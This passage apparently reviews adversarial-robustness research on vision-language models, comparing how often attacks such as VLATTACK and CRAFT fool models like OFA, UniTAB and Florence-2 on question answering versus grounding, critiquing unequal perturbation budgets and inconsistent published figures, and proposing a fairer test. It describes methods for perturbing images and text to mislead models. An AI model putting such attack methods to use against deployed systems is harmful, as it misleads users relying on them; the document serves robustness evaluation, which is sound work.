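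LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.2 Vision from 2024, so these results don't show how robust current models are. The low scores that Nie and colleagues reported for newer models, such as 0.217 for Claude 4, come from transfer attacks. Outsiders can't compute gradients for a model whose weights are secret, so they can't run a white-box attack or check properly for gradient masking.

They can still run some of the checks by raising the budget, computing the attack on several models, and replacing the photograph completely to see what an unlimited budget would achieve. If success rises steeply with the budget or varies widely between source models, the original low rate reflects the attack's weakness more than the victim model's robustness. ViLT looked safe from VQAttack until Yin and colleagues computed the attack on ViLT's own pre-trained version, which shows how large the error can be.

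## Comparing attacks on question answering with attacks on grounding

VLATTACK fooled UniTAB on 93.40% of RefCOCO+ phrases and 62.20% of VQAv2 questions, which suggests that grounding is the more fragile task, but the OFA results suggest the opposite, at 58.14% of phrases and 78.82% of questions. In both comparisons, Yin and colleagues allowed a stronger attack on question answering, where each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, than on grounding, where the limit was 4/255.

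They chose the smaller budget because changing a single coordinate can greatly affect a box, and because it would make differences between attacks easier to see. This makes sense for ranking attacks, since their image attack already fools UniTAB on 91% of phrases at 4/255, and several attacks might come close to 100% at 16/255. But it also makes the tasks much harder to compare.

### What the unequal budgets allow

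If a larger budget never lowers an attack's success rate, VLATTACK would fool UniTAB on at least 93.40% of phrases and at most 62.20% of questions at any shared budget from 4/255 to 16/255. Grounding would then be at least 31 points more fragile. The gap also stays between 30 and 33 points when Yin and colleagues replace PGD with either of two later search methods.

No such argument works for OFA, and either task could be more fragile at equal budgets. At 16/255, the rate for phrases could be anywhere from 58.14% to 100%, and at 4/255, the rate for questions could be as high as 78.82%.

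On the same assumption, OFA's results show that grounding is more fragile than visual entailment on that model. VLATTACK fooled OFA on 41.78% of visual entailment items at 16/255, but on 58.14% of RefCOCO+ items with a quarter of that budget.

The separate image and text attacks show more about where the gaps come from. RefCOCOg is the grounding dataset with longer phrases.

| Victim and attack | VQAv2, 16/255 | RefCOCO+, 4/255 | RefCOCOg, 4/255 |
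|---|---|---|---|
| UniTAB, image only | 48.40% | 90.96% | 91.31% |
| UniTAB, text only | 14.20% | 6.40% | 22.03% |
| UniTAB, full VLATTACK | 62.20% | 93.40% | 95.61% |
| OFA, image only | 54.05% | 46.44% | 54.63% |
| OFA, text only | 10.22% | 4.66% | 19.23% |
| OFA, full VLATTACK | 78.82% | 58.14% | 73.30% |

On OFA, the attack success rate is 8 points higher for questions than for RefCOCO+ phrases under the image-only attack, and 21 points higher under the full attack. Most of the gap therefore appears once VLATTACK starts changing words. If the image-only figures approximate the results of the first stage, the later stages succeeded on 54% of the questions that the first stage failed on but only 22% of the phrases, which leave less room for edits.

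The image attack fools OFA about as often on RefCOCOg with a budget of 4/255 as on VQAv2 with a budget of 16/255. At equal budgets, OFA would probably be easier to fool on RefCOCOg than on VQAv2, and the same could be true of RefCOCO+.

The pixel budget doesn't affect the text-only rates. On both models, the VQAv2 rate falls between those for RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, so even with equal limits on the text, whether question answering or grounding is more vulnerable depends on the grounding dataset.

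UniTAB's large gap may also have a cause unrelated to the fragility of grounding. VLATTACK generates its image perturbations using the pre-trained model, and according to Yin and colleagues, UniTAB's pre-training concentrates on matching words with boxes, while OFA's covers a wider mix of tasks. Fine-tuning UniTAB for grounding may therefore change it less than fine-tuning it for question answering, which would help the perturbations carry over to the grounding version. A white-box attack on each fine-tuned version would test this explanation.

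### Other differences between the tasks

The budget is the easiest difference to correct, because researchers only need to rerun the attacks. The others are listed below with possible remedies.

| Difference | VQAv2 | RefCOCO+ | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rule | Any answer except the top label | IoU of 0.5 or less | Partial: score the same outputs under several rules |
| Base rate | Zero for untargeted attacks on initially correct items | The same | For targeted attacks, measure it and choose targets that the model never returns unprompted |
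| Output form | Usually a word or two | Four coordinates | Partial: offer a fixed number of answers or boxes |
| Text length | About 6 words | About 3.5 words | Attack only the image |
| Clean accuracy | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Report accuracy on all items before and after the attack |
| Items that survive selection | Questions with the top answer | Phrases with a correct box | Match items on difficulty and the model's confidence |

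The success rule alone could change which task has the higher attack success rate on OFA. In the human check on ViLT, the share of answers that people called definitely wrong was 57% of VLATTACK's automatic success rate. If the same ratio held for OFA, VLATTACK's success rate on questions would fall from 78.82% to about 45%, below its rate on phrases. But people might also accept some boxes that fail the IoU rule, such as slightly stretched ones, which would lower the rate on phrases too, and nobody has checked those boxes. Workers could judge both tasks by the same standard if they were asked whether each output would mislead a user.

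Even with a base rate of zero, guessing is more useful in question answering than in grounding. Goyal and colleagues found that a model without an image still scored 43% on VQAv2, so an attack that only hid the photograph would leave many answers correct. In grounding, a model that picked at random among four similar objects would find the right one only a quarter of the time, and a model that writes its own coordinates would probably do worse. Researchers can measure this difference by replacing each photograph with an unrelated one and counting how many outputs stay correct.

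The form of the output can make grounding easier or harder to attack. If each of a box's four coordinates had an independent 20% chance of moving far enough to ruin it, 59% of boxes would fail. But a box can still be correct if a coordinate moves a little, whereas changing a correct count from "3" to "4" always makes it wrong. Giving the model four possible answers or four possible boxes would equalise the number of options but remove stretched boxes from the test.

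Selecting items that the model got right before the attack doesn't make the question answering and grounding samples equally difficult. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly and finds 85% of objects, the grounding sample may include more items that it only just got right.

### Which comparisons the published results support

The results are best suited to comparing two attacks on the same task. On RefCOCO+ with OFA, Yin and colleagues' image attack succeeds on 46.44% of phrases, and the older FDA succeeds on 33.26%. Both attacks use the same model, budget and success rule, and each makes one altered image, so the 13-point difference is good evidence that the newer attack is stronger in this setting.

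Two models can also be compared on one task, with some reservations. At 4/255, VLATTACK fools UniTAB on 93.40% of RefCOCO+ phrases and OFA on 58.14%. Each model is tested on its own sample of correct phrases, but this probably doesn't explain OFA's lower rate, because Yin and colleagues describe OFA as the better model overall, so its sample should contain more of the hard phrases. On VQAv2, where the budget is 16/255 for both models, OFA is more fragile, so neither model is more robust on both tasks, at least against this attack.

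Comparisons of the same attack on two tasks are the least well supported. Besides the unequal budgets, the tasks often use different metrics. For example, Malik and colleagues report that better image encoders raised LLaVA's results under attack by 28 points on CIDEr, a captioning metric, and by 11.7% in VQA accuracy. These figures don't show which task gained more, because the two scales aren't comparable.

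An attack that does not depend on the task can use the same altered image to test both question answering and grounding. *VEAttack* reports that one such attack, which disturbs only the image encoder, lowered performance by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on question answering. However, these percentages are drops in different scores, CIDEr for captioning and VQA accuracy for question answering, and neither is for grounding.

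### CrossVLAD and joint success rates

CrossVLAD is a benchmark that asks one altered image to mislead the same model in four tasks. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built it from 3,000 COCO photographs. Each attack tries to make one object look like another kind of object, such as a cat like a dog. It has to succeed in these tasks:

- **Captioning:** the model's caption mentions a dog and no cat.
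- **Detection:** the model lists the objects in the photograph and puts a box labelled "dog" on the cat.
- **Region categorisation:** given the cat's box, the model names its contents as a dog.
- **Localisation:** asked to find a dog, the model returns a box around the cat.

For detection and localisation, the box must have an IoU above 0.6 with the cat's true box. CTSR-4 is the share of photographs on which the attack succeeds in all four tasks, and CTSR-3 is the share on which it succeeds in at least three.

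CrossVLAD doesn't include VQAv2 question answering or RefCOCO+ grounding, but two of its tasks are similar. Region categorisation resembles answering the question "What is this?", and localisation resembles grounding a one-word phrase. However, a localisation attack succeeds when the box is in the right place but under the wrong name, whereas an attack on RefCOCO+ succeeds when the box is wrong. CrossVLAD also avoids photographs that contain several objects of the same category, while RefCOCO+ requires them. Its target objects fill 10% to 50% of the image.

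Zhao and colleagues designed an attack called CRAFT for this benchmark. It changes the image so that the model's representation of the cat moves towards the word "dog" and away from "cat" and other categories. They compared it with attacks that each make the attacker's chosen output more probable in a single task. These are the results on Florence-2, a model that performs all four tasks, at 16/255:

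| Attack | Captioning | Detection | Region categorisation | Localisation | CTSR-4 | CTSR-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Made for captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% | 30.5% |
| Made for detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Made for region categorisation | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% | 56.8% |
| Made for localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% | 25.2% |
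| CRAFT | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% | 60.9% |

The base rates are close to zero, partly because Zhao and colleagues excluded photographs that already contained the target category.

Which task looks more fragile depends on the attack. The attack made for region categorisation works about equally well on both tasks, but the attack made for localisation rarely changes the name the model gives the region. A fairer comparison uses the strongest attack on each task, which gives 84.9% for region categorisation and 73.6% for localisation.

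CTSR-4 can't exceed the lowest of the four separate success rates. CRAFT's CTSR-4 is 47.1%, and its lowest separate rate is 56.5%, for detection. So on 83% of the photographs where CRAFT succeeded in detection, it also succeeded in the other three tasks. If successes in the four tasks were independent, CTSR-4 would be 24%. CRAFT may often change the object's identity in a representation that all four tasks share, but some photographs may also be easy to attack in every task.

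CTSR-4 doesn't show which task the attack failed on. The attack made for captioning succeeds on 93.5% of captions, yet its CTSR-4 is only 21.3%. Adding a fifth task that no attack could affect would lower the joint rate for all five to zero without making the other four any safer.

Together, the two joint rates put limits on the separate ones. Let a be CTSR-4, b be CTSR-3 and p₁ to p₄ be the four separate success rates. A photograph counted in a contributes four successes, one counted only in b contributes three, and any other contributes between zero and two. So

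$$a+3b\;\le\;p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4\;\le\;2+a+b$$

For CRAFT on Florence-2, this puts the average separate rate between 57% and 77%, and the actual average is 71%. CRAFT's results on another model, UnifiedIO-2, fail the same check. The joint rates are 48.5% and 65.2%, which means the four separate rates must add up to at least 244%. The published ones add up to 240.4%, so at least one of the six figures must be wrong.

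### How the order changes with the budget

A follow-up study shows how much the order of two tasks can depend on the budget. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, attacked Florence-2 on CrossVLAD with a method that develops several perturbations in parallel and combines the best ones. They tested it at five budgets:

| Budget | Region categorisation | Localisation | CTSR-4 |
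|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2.6% | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| 8/255 | 44.0% | 70.5% | 26.3% |
| 16/255 | 74.2% | 67.3% | 44.1% |
| 32/255 | 84.6% | 62.8% | 44.3% |
| 64/255 | 88.6% | 58.5% | 41.7% |

Localisation is far more fragile than region categorisation at 4/255 but less fragile from 16/255 upwards. With the unequal budgets from VLATTACK, region categorisation at 16/255 (74.2%) would look more fragile than localisation at 4/255 (63.6%), even though localisation's figure is 61 points higher when both are attacked at 4/255. Unequal budgets could also explain the order of OFA's results on VQAv2 and RefCOCO+.

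The results also cast some doubt on the assumption behind the UniTAB comparison. Localisation success falls as the budget grows beyond 8/255. The attack is designed to change the object's representation and doesn't search directly for a localisation error, so a larger change can fail to produce one. VLATTACK also attacks representations, but any wrong output counts as success, so a similar fall seems less likely.

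The perturbation budget also matters when comparing attacks. Lin and colleagues use 32/255 in their main comparison, but their results for four older attacks are identical to those Zhao and colleagues reported at 16/255. In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues list their attack's CTSR-4 as 62.3%, which is its CTSR-3. The correct figure, 44.3%, is only about 2 points above the 42.0% for the attack designed for region categorisation.

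### A fair test

A fair comparison would use the same photographs for both tasks. This is possible because VQAv2's training questions cover the COCO split that RefCOCO+ uses. Based on the datasets' averages, the RefCOCO+ validation set covers about 1,500 photographs, which have about 8,000 VQAv2 questions. Researchers could pair a phrase with a question about the same object, such as "woman in red shirt" and "What is the woman holding?", and write new questions where VQAv2 has no suitable one.

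Researchers comparing the two kinds of attack would have to keep their test photographs out of the model's training data for both tasks. *12-in-1* (2019) documents that test photographs from one vision-language task often appear in another's training data. A model could then learn from a grounding phrase such as "blue striped ball" the answer to a later question about the ball's colour. In that project, removing the test photographs from every task's training data reduced the data by about 11% on average.

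One model with a single set of weights should perform both tasks, and the attacker should have full access to it. This removes any difference in how well perturbations carry over from a pre-trained version. The text should stay unchanged. Researchers could then run two kinds of attack:

- **A shared attack** disturbs the image representation without using the question or the phrase. It shows which task suffers more from the same altered image.
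- **Separate attacks** aim directly at the correct answer or the correct box. They show how easily an attacker can break each task.

The separate attacks need a new perturbation for each question and each phrase. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *QAVA* that a model may still answer other questions correctly about an image altered for one question. It would therefore be unfair to use a new perturbation for every question or phrase in one task but only one per photograph in the other.

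Attacks on both tasks should use the same budgets, number of steps, and step size relative to the budget. VLATTACK's fixed step of 2.55/255 is 64% of a 4/255 budget but only 16% of a 16/255 budget. Researchers should also check that adding steps no longer raises the success rate in either task.

Testing perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 would give a curve of failure rate against budget for each task. The budget at which half the items fail could summarise each curve. Linear interpolation between the measured points in Lin and colleagues' results puts this budget at about 10/255 for region categorisation. For localisation, it is below 4/255. If the curves cross, neither task is more fragile at every budget.

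Each curve should start with the base rate on unaltered photographs. Testing random noise at each budget would show how much damage occurs without searching for a perturbation, and testing unrelated photographs would show how often the model guesses correctly. Researchers should score answers by both the top-label and accepted-answers rules, and boxes at IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. If the ranking is the same under all four combinations, it is unlikely to result from the choice of scoring rule.

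If the model got both items right on 900 of the 1,500 photographs, and the attack broke only one of the two on 40% of those, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 points. That is sensitive enough to detect gaps as large as those on UniTAB and OFA. Because the gaps on those two models ran in opposite directions, a general conclusion about the tasks would require repeating the test on several models.
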